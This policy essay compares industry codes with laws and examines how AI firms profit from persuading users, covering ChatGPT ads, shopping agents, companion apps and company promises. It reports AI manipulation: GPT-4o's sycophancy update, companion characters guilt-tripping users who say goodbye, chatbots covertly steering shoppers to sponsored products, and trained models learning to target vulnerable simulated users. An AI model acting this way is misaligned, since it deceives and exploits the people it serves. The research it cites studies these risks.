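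A newer review, *Legal and regulatory instruments for NCD prevention* (Heenan, Hart and colleagues, 2024), supports the same conclusion more strongly. It collected evaluations of rules on tobacco, alcohol, unhealthy food and pollution in richer countries. Government rules had at least some effect in 58 of 90 cases, while self-regulation did in two of 27.

Even those two offer only weak support for industry codes. A public health organisation wrote and ran one of them to counter the alcohol industry's own scheme. In the other, firms complied well with guidelines that didn't match the Attorney General's recommendations.

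The comparison is a bit unfair because most of the government rules limited the availability of a product, while 88% of the industry codes dealt with marketing, which is harder to define. But the gap remains even among food policies, where 22 of 31 government rules had some effect, against at most one of 17 industry codes. Heenan and colleagues also accepted each study's conclusions without assessing its methods, and only seven of the evaluations reported health outcomes.

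Critics of industry codes can claim more than the evidence supports. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, a review of reviews, found two earlier reviews that covered the alcohol industry's own advertising codes. One had found no evidence for or against the codes. The other had concluded from a single study that they didn't work, but the evidence it presented didn't support that conclusion. It seems that nobody knows whether the alcohol advertising codes work.

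Ngqangashe, Friel and Schram (2022), in *The regulatory governance conditions that lead to food policies achieving improvements*, compared 29 food policies in 13 countries and identified comprehensive monitoring as necessary for a policy to have an impact. Monitoring isn't always sufficient, as the chemical industry found when it hired auditors to check paperwork. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied Chinese firms that all held the same type of international certificate. How closely a firm followed the standard depended partly on whether its customers checked and how it expected them to respond if it didn't comply. This fits the British advertising system, which relies on media owners who can refuse an advert.

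### Laws fail too

Codes should be compared with real laws, which also work imperfectly. Italy banned nearly all gambling advertising in 2019, and operators responded with lookalike brands such as "LeoVegas.news", which kept their names visible in professional football. Belgium's ban has exceptions and transition periods that run until 2028, and firms have moved money into podcasts and their own media.

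Spain did better with a law that, among other limits, stopped gambling firms from using promotions to attract new customers. The restrictions permanently reduced the number of new accounts and the total amount people bet, according to an analysis of data from 2013 to 2023, but had no effect on active accounts or deposits. Firms seem to have redirected their bonuses to existing customers. The Spanish Supreme Court has since struck down parts of the law.

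Gatekeepers can also get compliance without much effect. In 2022 the streaming platform Twitch banned streams of unlicensed gambling sites, and the streamers it targeted cut their weekly gambling streams by 63%. But traffic to the gambling sites didn't meaningfully fall.

Torrance and colleagues conclude that only comprehensive laws will work. Their evidence that narrow rules fail is stronger than their evidence that broad ones succeed, since the near-total bans they reviewed weren't fully effective either. They cite a study of 30 European jurisdictions in which more restrictions were associated with lower rates of disordered gambling, but outright bans didn't show the same link.

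### The best case for codes

Defenders of self-regulation say that it is quicker and cheaper than law and can cover conduct that law can't. Their best British example is probably the system for misleading adverts. Its levy, which advertisers pay rather than taxpayers, worked out at about £500 in 2025 for each advert changed or removed. Taking thousands of advertisers to court over slogans would make little sense. The system can also resolve an obvious breach within days, whereas the law on junk food adverts took more than five years to go from proposal to ban.

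Industry experts also know things that officials don't. *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* gives this and the savings for government as the two main theoretical arguments for industry codes. But it points out that a code can permit whatever suits the whole industry. If a code lets every maker of a type of drug exaggerate what the drug is for, no maker has a reason to complain.

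A code may also work better than a law that nobody enforces. *Healthy people and healthy profits* argues this about diet and disease, where national rules can be expensive to enforce.

The claim that codes are cheap is mostly untested, though. RSPB found almost no evidence on whether voluntary schemes cost less than regulation for the same result, and negotiating them takes staff and time. The British government apparently used 31 civil servants and 17 person-years of work to agree 42 voluntary climate deals, and Denmark spent two and a half years negotiating an agreement on packaging waste. A code can also keep a better rule from being adopted. Ingredients Network reports on a review which found that companies had used voluntary action to prevent mandatory regulation, as the cigarette makers did in the 1960s.

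The strongest argument for private codes is their reach. A European supermarket can refuse to buy vegetables from an African farmer whose methods European governments have no power to regulate. Maurer, writing in The Regulatory Review, says that private food standards in Europe have changed farming from Africa to Australia. The buyers don't all have to agree. Once enough big ones insist on a standard, suppliers lose money if they specialise in serving the rest, which removes the incentive to free-ride. He adds that big buyers often share control of a standard with outsiders such as environmental groups, partly to make it credible to the public.

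This works because the customer is powerful, knows what it wants and can check what it's getting. A supermarket can send back a lorry of substandard beans. A payday borrower who needs money urgently is in no position to turn down a loan on poor terms, and someone who doesn't realise that a joke is a gambling advert doesn't know there is anything to object to.

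## How can a company profit when its AI persuades or manipulates users?

People ask popular chatbots for advice and describe their plans, budgets and worries as they do. This makes it easier for a chatbot company to hide a sales pitch than for a gambling firm, which has to disguise its pitch to football fans as a joke. The chatbot company can earn money from these conversations by selling adverts, taking a cut of purchases, or charging a subscription that people keep because they have grown used to the product or fond of it.

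### Adverts next to the answer

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out plans to show adverts below ChatGPT's answers for adults using the free version or the $8-a-month Go subscription. More expensive subscriptions would have none. The company promised that adverts would not influence the answers.

OpenAI's system chooses an advert to suit the current conversation. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says the system may also draw on the user's wider use of ChatGPT, depending on their country and settings. Someone planning a trip might type "Santa Fe hotels" into a search engine, but tell a chatbot that they have a $900 budget, a toddler and a bad back. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that this could make chatbot adverts unusually lucrative, because other advertising companies often have to infer what people want.

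Most ChatGPT advertising campaigns now use bidding based on clicks or on outcomes such as sales. Suppose 1,000 people ask about hotels, 20 of them click on the advert below the answer, and the hotel pays $2 a click. OpenAI earns $40. If ChatGPT described that hotel a little more favourably in its answer and 30 people clicked, OpenAI would earn $60 without showing more adverts. Keeping the promise to keep adverts out of the answers therefore costs OpenAI potential revenue, and that cost rises as its advertising business grows.

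OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. In August 2026 the company reported annualised advertising revenue of $1bn, a figure that scales recent income up to a full year. The rate was $2bn before the holiday season and $3bn after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3bn rate may just be a seasonal peak.

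Even $3bn is only about 6% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, but the company has told investors to expect much more. Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI projects its advertising business will hit $102B in revenue by 2030*, reports its internal forecasts. Dividing the total by the revenue per user gives the number of users it seems to be counting:

| Year | Forecast advertising revenue | Forecast revenue per user | Implied number of users |
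|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.4bn | $3.50 | 0.7 billion |
| 2027 | $11bn | $12 | 0.9 billion |
| 2030 | $102bn | nearly $60 | 1.7 billion |

The number of users rises about two and a half times, while the revenue from each one rises 17 times. OpenAI could get some of that increase by showing more adverts or from advertisers bidding higher prices. But it would reach $60 much more easily if the adverts also became better at getting people to buy.

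OpenAI's forecast may well be wrong. In July 2026 the research firm Emarketer expected the whole AI industry to earn only $1bn from chat adverts that year and $5.41bn in 2030, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's ambitious ad revenue goals look like AI-generated money, analysis says* (2026). Emarketer thought OpenAI could miss its 2026 target by 90%, which now looks too gloomy, because three months at a rate of $1bn a year or more would bring in the remaining 10%. But OpenAI will probably still miss the target. If its adverts earned at a rate of $1bn a year from February to August, $2bn from September to November and $3bn in December, they would bring in about $1.3bn.

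Meta makes money from chats less directly. Since December 2025, it has used people's conversations with its AI in most countries to help choose the adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta can profit from this even if the chatbot sells nothing, because a user who talks about hiking is worth more to a boot maker advertising on Instagram.

### When the AI does the shopping

A company can also charge shops a fee on sales made through its AI. InternetRetailing's *Shopify merchants face 4% OpenAI fee on ChatGPT sales, reports The Information* (January 2026) described a planned 4% fee for merchants who sold through OpenAI's checkout. But people researched products in ChatGPT without completing their purchases there, according to TechRound, and OpenAI moved the payment step to retailers' own apps. Search Engine Land suggested that this could make adverts more important, since OpenAI would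 earn from helping people find products instead of from the sale.

Personal agents, which carry out tasks for the user, could bring the sale back. Meta launched one called Muse on 8 September 2026. OpenAI announced its own agents, called Dots, three weeks later, and opened them to a cheaper subscription tier on 2 December. According to Parvez's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026), both products can access users' emails, logins and calendars. OpenAI had also agreed a deal with Visa so that its agents could eventually pay without the user checking out each time. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) says users would be able to set spending caps, restrict which merchants the agent can use and require their own approval.

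Those controls help against overspending, but they wouldn't catch an agent that chooses badly. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy printer ink for under $40. It finds the right cartridge at $31 from one shop and $38 from another, and the second shop pays the agent's owner a 4% commission. If the agent chooses the second shop, its owner earns $1.52 and the user pays $7 more. The ink arrives, fits the printer and costs less than the cap, so the user sees no reason to complain. The chance of detection in the penalty formula would therefore be very low. This example is invented and doesn't describe Dots or Muse.

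A shopper comparing prices on a website can at least see the cheaper cartridge, but someone using an AI agent may not, because they use the agent to avoid having to look.

### Subscriptions, habit and affection

OpenAI announced on 2 December that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Every answer uses computing power that the company has to pay for, so the most profitable subscriber is one who pays every month and hardly uses the product, like a gym member who stops going but never cancels. Subscriptions therefore give a company less reason than adverts do to keep people talking, but just as much reason to make leaving feel difficult.

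Affection can keep users paying without any fine print. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company gave paying subscribers the old model back. This was a reasonable response to unhappy customers, but it also meant that anyone who missed GPT-4o had to pay to use it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. So few users were not worth much to a company of that size, however attached they were.

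It is worth much more to the makers of companion apps, whose product is a character that acts as a friend or partner. These apps mostly sell subscriptions and extras. Replika, for example, charges for a romantic relationship with its character. The market is small. TechCrunch reported in August 2025, using estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures, that companion apps were on track to take in about $120m that year. The top 10% of the apps took 89% of the money.

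Companion apps also lose many of their customers quickly, so they have a lot to gain from keeping them longer. Someone who pays $10 a month and leaves after three months brings in $30. If the character persuades them to stay for a year, they bring in $120. The company earns the extra $90 whether they stay because the character cheers them up, which is what they paid for, or because it makes them feel guilty about leaving, which is manipulation.

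### Investors are waiting

OpenAI has more reason than most to look for extra income. Its annualised revenue was about $50bn at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). It expects to burn $45bn of cash in 2026, and Huxiu puts the forecast for 2027 at another $40bn. It first hoped to raise $30bn, has struggled to complete a $20bn funding round, and plans to go public in 2027.

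A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130bn on its balance sheet, which would cover almost three years at the 2026 rate. But the company is preparing to list its shares and needs to convince investors that it can grow. When reporters asked about the slowdown, its spokespeople pointed to advertising, which they said was "scaling rapidly". A promise to limit what adverts can do now restricts the part of the business that OpenAI most wants investors to notice.

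### Changing people's minds

Whether a company profits from persuading or manipulating users depends partly on how persuasive its AI is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, three experiments with almost 77,000 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for one side, typically for about nine minutes, and then rated the statement again. Control groups showed how much ratings changed without the persuasion.

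A chat with one of OpenAI's models moved people's opinions 41% to 52% further than a message written by the same model, and 36% to 42% of the chat's effect remained a month later.

Ordinary techniques made models more persuasive. Telling a model to pack its arguments with facts and evidence made it up to 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive. In the most effective version of this training, a second model learned from earlier conversations which replies tended to change people's minds, then picked the most promising reply from several drafts. This made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as a much larger one from OpenAI. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

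When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive techniques, opinions moved by about 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. A 16-point shift would move someone from 42 (mildly against) to 58 (mildly in favour).

Changing someone's mind with good evidence isn't manipulation. But the models persuaded people by producing many factual claims quickly, and the techniques that made them more persuasive also made more of those claims false. A company could train a shopping assistant the same way, with better data than the researchers had, because a sale is easier to record than a change of opinion.

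Chatbots are less persuasive when people already have firm views. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. One that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points in Canada and Poland, where people may have known less about the candidates. Most people care less about brands of everyday products than about the presidency, so a shopping assistant could probably sway them more easily.

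### Steering people to a sponsored book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with real products. In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an ebook to receive, using an ordinary search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. The search page put these books in prominent positions, and the chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them.

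About 22% of the people who used the search page chose a sponsored book, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. With the persuading chatbot, 61% did. That is about 390 extra sales of sponsored books for every 1,000 shoppers, even though the researchers had chosen those books at random.

Most of the participants didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them. When the researchers told the model to hide its intentions, fewer than 10% noticed the steering. Labelling the books "Sponsored" didn't significantly reduce the effect. This weakens the case for codes that rely on labels, like the one for influencers. A shopper can learn from a label that somebody paid, but still hears a fluent case for that book and no case for the others.

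An earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), found something similar with adverts inside answers. Tang, Sun and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its replies. Participants struggled to spot the adverts and preferred the replies that contained hidden ones. They also tended to ignore the link that explained the advertising. Some tried to change their advertising settings by asking the same chatbot that was showing them the adverts.

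The people in both experiments had little to lose. Someone choosing a free ebook might take the first decent suggestion, but would probably be more careful with a mortgage. Both experiments tested what a company could do if it let adverts into the answer, whereas the adverts ChatGPT now carries are labelled and sit below it. OpenAI has said it will explore ways for businesses to interact with users that are "more native". The word usually describes adverts that blend in with the content around them, though OpenAI's statement doesn't have to mean putting adverts in the answer.

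### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps already use some of these techniques on their customers. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp collected 1,200 replies to a user saying goodbye, 200 from each of six popular apps. A language model played the user, chatted for a while and then said it was leaving.

In five of the apps, the character answered the user's goodbye with an emotionally manipulative message 37% of the time on average, with rates from about 13% to 59%. Some messages made the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), some ignored the goodbye, and some tempted the user with something interesting, such as a new selfie. The sixth app, a wellbeing service called Flourish, produced no manipulative messages, so a companion app can function without them.

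De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The manipulative replies led to as many as 14 times more messages after the goodbye than a neutral reply did. Very few messages followed the neutral reply, so even the extended conversations were short, but each extra message gave the app another chance to hold the user's attention. People mostly stayed because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves.

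People who noticed the manipulation were more likely to say they would stop using the app or criticise it to others, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid such tactics. But the reaction was strongest against needy or controlling messages. Tempting people with a selfie kept them talking and annoyed them less, so an app that dropped only the unpopular tactics could keep one of the most effective.

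### What happens outside the experiment

Nobody has shown that companies are getting effects of this size from their ordinary users. Researchers paid participants to read the chatbot's replies, but many users would skim them or close the window. In the political experiments, participants heard one side for nine minutes, whereas voters also hear from friends, newspapers and the other party. Participants reported their opinions and intentions, but researchers didn't observe how they voted.

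The limited commercial evidence is less impressive than the experiments. Shoppers showed little interest in buying inside ChatGPT. Several days before OpenAI announced that ChatGPT adverts had first reached a $1bn revenue rate, advertising agencies were saying on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results from them, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI replied with success stories, including a retailer whose sales were three times its advertising spend over 28 days. Companies tend to publish their best cases, and the agencies that complain may not be typical either.

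The experiments could also understate the effects of long-term use. Someone who has used the same assistant every day for a year may trust it more than an unfamiliar chatbot in a survey, and the assistant may have a long record of what has influenced them. These effects can't be measured in a one-off conversation. Companies could measure them by comparing millions of users who see slightly different versions of a product, but they rarely publish the results.

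### Manipulation that nobody ordered

The way companies train a chatbot can lead it to manipulate people without anyone instructing it to. By contrast, a manager who wants a payday lender's staff to push loan rollovers has to tell them to, and an inspector may find that instruction in a training manual.

Developers train a model partly by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be part of the score. Suppose users send ChatGPT their business plans, and an honest reply that points out a serious flaw gets a thumbs-up 60% of the time, while one that calls the plan brilliant gets a thumbs-up 75% of the time. Training on those ratings would push the model towards calling plans brilliant, even though nobody wrote a rule in favour of flattery. If the score were time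 spent in the chat instead, training would favour whatever kept users there, which could include making them feel guilty about leaving.

Something like the first case happened at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it far too agreeable. Users posted conversations in which it praised terrible business ideas and supported someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

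OpenAI gave an unusually frank account in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The GPT-4o update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal keeping flattery in check.

OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to rely on the positive results. It later called that the wrong decision and said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

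*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model again. They also became more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to repair it. Asking users what they like is therefore a poor way to find out whether a chatbot is good for them.

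A model can also learn to manipulate only some users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The users and settings were artificial, and a real company would combine user approval with other training signals. But the result resembles the economics of gambling, where a few vulnerable customers can bring in a large share of the money, except that the model can find those customers without a manager having to identify them.

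It can be hard to judge a company's intentions from its product. De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell from the outside whether the makers of companion apps had instructed the characters to use guilt-inducing goodbyes or whether the characters had picked them up in training. Users get the same message either way, and the effect on the company's income is the same.

OpenAI noticed its mistake quickly because the flattery was ridiculous and users mocked it publicly. Milder flattery would have been much harder to spot, and it would have scored as an improvement in the company's user tests.

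## What have AI companies promised, and have they kept earlier promises?

OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days because anyone could see what was wrong with it. When users can't see the problem, they have to rely on the company's promises and on whoever checks that it keeps them.

AI companies usually write their own promises about manipulation, so most of these promises aren't industry codes. A company can change the wording by itself, and no trade association can expel it for breaking a promise. The closest thing to a shared code is a set of commitments that 16 companies made to the White House, and those barely address manipulation.

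### OpenAI's advertising principles

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of adverts and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model*. On 16 January 2026 the company announced adverts anyway, along with five principles. One of them, that advertising must support OpenAI's mission, is too vague to break. OpenAI worded the other four more precisely:

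| Principle | Key wording | Who outside OpenAI could notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer independence | "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" | Almost nobody |
| Conversation privacy | "We keep your conversations with ChatGPT private from advertisers" | Advertisers |
| Choice and control | "We'll always offer a way to not see ads in ChatGPT" | Any user |
| Long-term value | "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" | Nobody, unless staff speak up |

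OpenAI has named no penalty for itself if it breaks these principles. The penalties in its *Ad policies* (2026), which go up to closing an account, apply only to advertisers.

OpenAI seems to have kept its promise to give people a choice about adverts, though opting out comes with conditions. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), people on the free version can turn adverts off if they accept fewer free messages a day, while people on the Go plan have to upgrade to avoid adverts.

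The promise about time spent concerns how many minutes people spend in a chat, so a company can keep it and still try to increase how many people come back each day. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT had set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI published the principle two months after that report, and the goal wouldn't have broken it.

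### Do the adverts change the answers?

The promise of answer independence matters most, because the chatbot in the ebook experiment persuaded people inside the conversation. It should be technically easy to keep. According to Communicate Online, OpenAI told the trade press that its advertising system runs separately from the model. If the model receives no adverts, they can't change the wording of its replies.

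Models respond to adverts they can read. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug advert raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

Models also tend to favour a sponsor when the company running them nudges them to. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that most models put the company's interests above the user's in a range of situations. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much 83% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase with sponsored options 94% of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a prompt of about 20 words defeated the sponsored recommendations in 12 models, but a shopper has to suspect bias before using it.

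This suggests that the models would favour advertisers if OpenAI changed its mind, so users are relying on the company's decision rather than on the models to refuse. It is not evidence that ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers now.

NYU Stern's centre argues that ordinary users can't check whether OpenAI has subtly changed the answers. Researchers could do a bit better by asking for a Santa Fe hotel from 1,000 free accounts with adverts on and 1,000 with adverts off. If one advertiser's hotel came up in 300 answers from the first group and 200 from the second, that would show that adverts were influencing the answers. But if OpenAI had trained the model itself to favour advertisers, both groups would get the same biased answers and the test wouldn't detect the bias.

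The promise also covers only ChatGPT's own answers. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that people can talk to after clicking an advert. Under OpenAI's *Ad tools terms*, its software can also write adverts for a campaign, "dynamically tailoring them to the context of a user's interaction". A business can therefore hold a persuasive conversation with someone who came to ChatGPT for advice without OpenAI breaking its promise about answers.

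Labels did little to protect shoppers in the ebook experiment, so knowing that a business pays for the agent may not protect users much either, even though they choose to click and most people know what to expect from a salesperson.

### What advertisers learn about users

OpenAI seems to have kept its promise to hide conversations from advertisers, even though they would probably like to see more. Advertisers get totals, such as the number of views and clicks. ChatGPT matches adverts to queries that OpenAI's system writes, and *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reports that advertisers can't see those queries and that OpenAI has no plans to show them.

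OpenAI's advertising system can use conversations that are kept private from advertisers. Its American test used the current conversation, past chats and the adverts a user had clicked before. OpenAI's European privacy policy is stricter, and *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that OpenAI needs a user's consent there to use past chats for adverts. Without consent, the system can still use the current chat, the user's location, the time of day and the type of device. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the same limit.

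A click on an ad can also reveal what a user was discussing, even if OpenAI shares none of the chat. For example, a shop that advertises only in conversations about adopting a child knows that anyone who clicks its ad was talking about adoption. OpenAI says it has guardrails against such narrow targeting, but it hasn't said what counts as too narrow.

### The rule that changed in April

In January and again in February, OpenAI said that adverts in its test were "not eligible to appear near sensitive or regulated topics" such as health, mental health and politics. It told the trade publication AdExchanger that it planned to expand into these subjects later.

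In April, about two months into its test of adverts in ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped blocking them by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, according to its changelog. The February announcement still contained its earlier statement about these adverts in August, although OpenAI had updated that page three times, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026).

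OpenAI promised this only for the test, and it published the change. But it was still calling the programme a pilot in May, and anyone who read the announcement instead of the changelog would have been misled.

The current policy, which OpenAI updated on 20 November 2026, still bars adverts from political conversations and ones about a user's own serious illness, grief or serious financial hardship. American companies can now get approval to advertise personal loans, insurance, medical tests and legal services. Whether the ban applies depends on how OpenAI's software classifies a conversation. Someone who says they can't pay the rent shouldn't see a loan advert, but someone in the same trouble who asks for the cheapest way to borrow $500 until Friday might. OpenAI says a passing reference to a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily keep adverts out of a conversation.

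The company SE Ranking tested 50,006 commercial prompts in July and got adverts on 28.69% of the healthcare ones, compared with 25.94% overall. Search Engine Journal points out that these were shopping queries, not personal health conversations, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules.

OpenAI is bringing in two outside firms, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, to evaluate where adverts appear. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes these as pilots of "brand suitability", which means protecting advertisers by keeping their adverts away from content that would embarrass them. Neither firm has announced a check on whether adverts change ChatGPT's answers.

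Independent researchers have had to simulate users to study adverts in ChatGPT. Lurie, Encarnación and colleagues set up 91 accounts, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 adverts, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Accounts representing poorer people were more likely to get adverts. The odds fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, which would make them a little over a third as high if that income were $50,000 higher. The study shows that outsiders can check some of what the system does, but not that OpenAI targets poor people, since advertisers may have chosen which areas to reach.

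### What the other companies say about adverts

Anthropic made the simplest promise, stating in *Claude is a space to think* that its chatbot "will remain ad-free". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free*, the promise came days after OpenAI's announcement and has three parts: no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on replies and no product placements that users didn't ask for. Anthropic's reasons were that many conversations are sensitive or personal, and that advertising would push it to chase engagement.

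Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of Claude. Users would notice a sponsored link the day it appeared, but a paid mention inside an answer would be much harder to spot. Anthropic faces no formal penalty for breaking the promise and has said only that it would explain its reasons if it did. Breaking it would make the company look foolish, though, because it ran Super Bowl commercials mocking chatbot ads. Keeping the promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers.

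Google has promised less. It put adverts into the AI summaries above its desktop search results in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for adverts in the Gemini chatbot. By September, *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (The Media Online, 2026) described advertising as moving into Gemini as well as ChatGPT. Google broke no promise, because Hassabis had only described its plans, but anyone who chose Gemini because of his statement got no lasting protection.

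Meta uses conversations with its AI to choose adverts elsewhere, but it has promised to leave some conversations out. These include chats about health, political views and sexual orientation, according to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), which also questions how Meta will tell them apart from other chats. For example, a man who asks for a running plan because his doctor is worried about his heart is talking about both health and sport. Meta decides how to classify the chat, and he has no way to find out what it decided. Meta doesn't use AI conversations this way in the UK, the EU or South Korea.

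xAI has gone the other way. In August 2025 Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, so there is no promise about independent answers to break.

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, began showing sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024 and promised that advertisers wouldn't write or edit the answers. By early 2026 it was phasing the adverts out because its executives thought users would start to doubt the answers. This decision supports the argument that honest companies can profit from trust, though Perplexity's adverts had brought in very little money, so it gave up less than OpenAI would by doing the same.

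### Instructions to the models themselves

Promises about adverts don't cover a model that flatters or manipulates people when no sponsor is involved. For that behaviour, companies rely on documents describing how they want their models to behave.

In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to steer users towards an agenda of the model's own, including by psychologically manipulating them or hiding relevant facts. Anthropic published a new version of its equivalent, Claude's constitution, in January 2026. Anthropic lets businesses that build products on Claude limit what it does, but not use it to manipulate customers against their own interests, for example by inventing a deadline or exploiting their emotions. It also wants people to return to Claude for the reason they return to a good friend, not out of compulsion.

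These rules cover more than the advertising promises, but they are harder to keep. A company can keep a promise not to sell adverts by not selling them, but its model may manipulate people even if the company doesn't want it to, because training can go wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited its models from flattering people when the company released an update to GPT-4o that did so.

OpenAI broke its own rule there, apparently by accident, and the only penalty was ridicule. Unlike most payday lenders, it admitted the mistake. Each company checks its own models against its own document and can rewrite the document whenever it likes. Publishing the document still helps, because outsiders can compare it with what the model does.

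### Children and companions

OpenAI promises not to show adverts to users who say they are under 18 or whose accounts its software predicts belong to under-18s. This promise is weakest where it relies on prediction. AdExchanger reported that OpenAI's next round of advert tests would include people who weren't logged in, and OpenAI has much less information for guessing their ages. In December 2025 OpenAI also added principles for teenagers to its Model Spec, including one that puts their safety ahead of other goals.

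OpenAI also bars adverts from conversations in which a user shows "unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT". This removes one way of profiting from attachment, though OpenAI can still sell the same person a subscription. OpenAI identifies these users with its own software.

The most expensive promise probably came from Character.AI, a companion company with many young users. In October 2025, facing lawsuits from families whose children had been harmed, it said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. To its credit, it did so on time. The company estimates users' ages itself, so some teenagers will have got round the ban, but it gave up a feature that had attracted teenagers to the product.

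Meta's record is worse. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. It then promised to train its AI to avoid such conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it said it would pause their access to its AI characters until it had built a new version. Meta had publicly promised to protect children while the guidelines were in place, and nobody outside the company could have checked them before the leak.

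### Scoring the White House commitments

The Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting them from theft, reporting their limits and researching risks to society. The companies were supposed to keep these commitments until regulations covered the same issues, but the government didn't set up a way to monitor whether they did.

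Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 smaller ones and searched the companies' own public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that each company had met each one. A company got one point for each commitment with enough evidence and none otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and commitment, agreed on about three-quarters of them and settled the rest with their colleagues.

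The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (both 67%). Apple scored lowest at 13%, although it had signed up only five months before the cut-off. The top six companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

The individual items show what companies found easy:

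| What the companies said they would do | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report what their models shouldn't be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real authority or resources | 2 |
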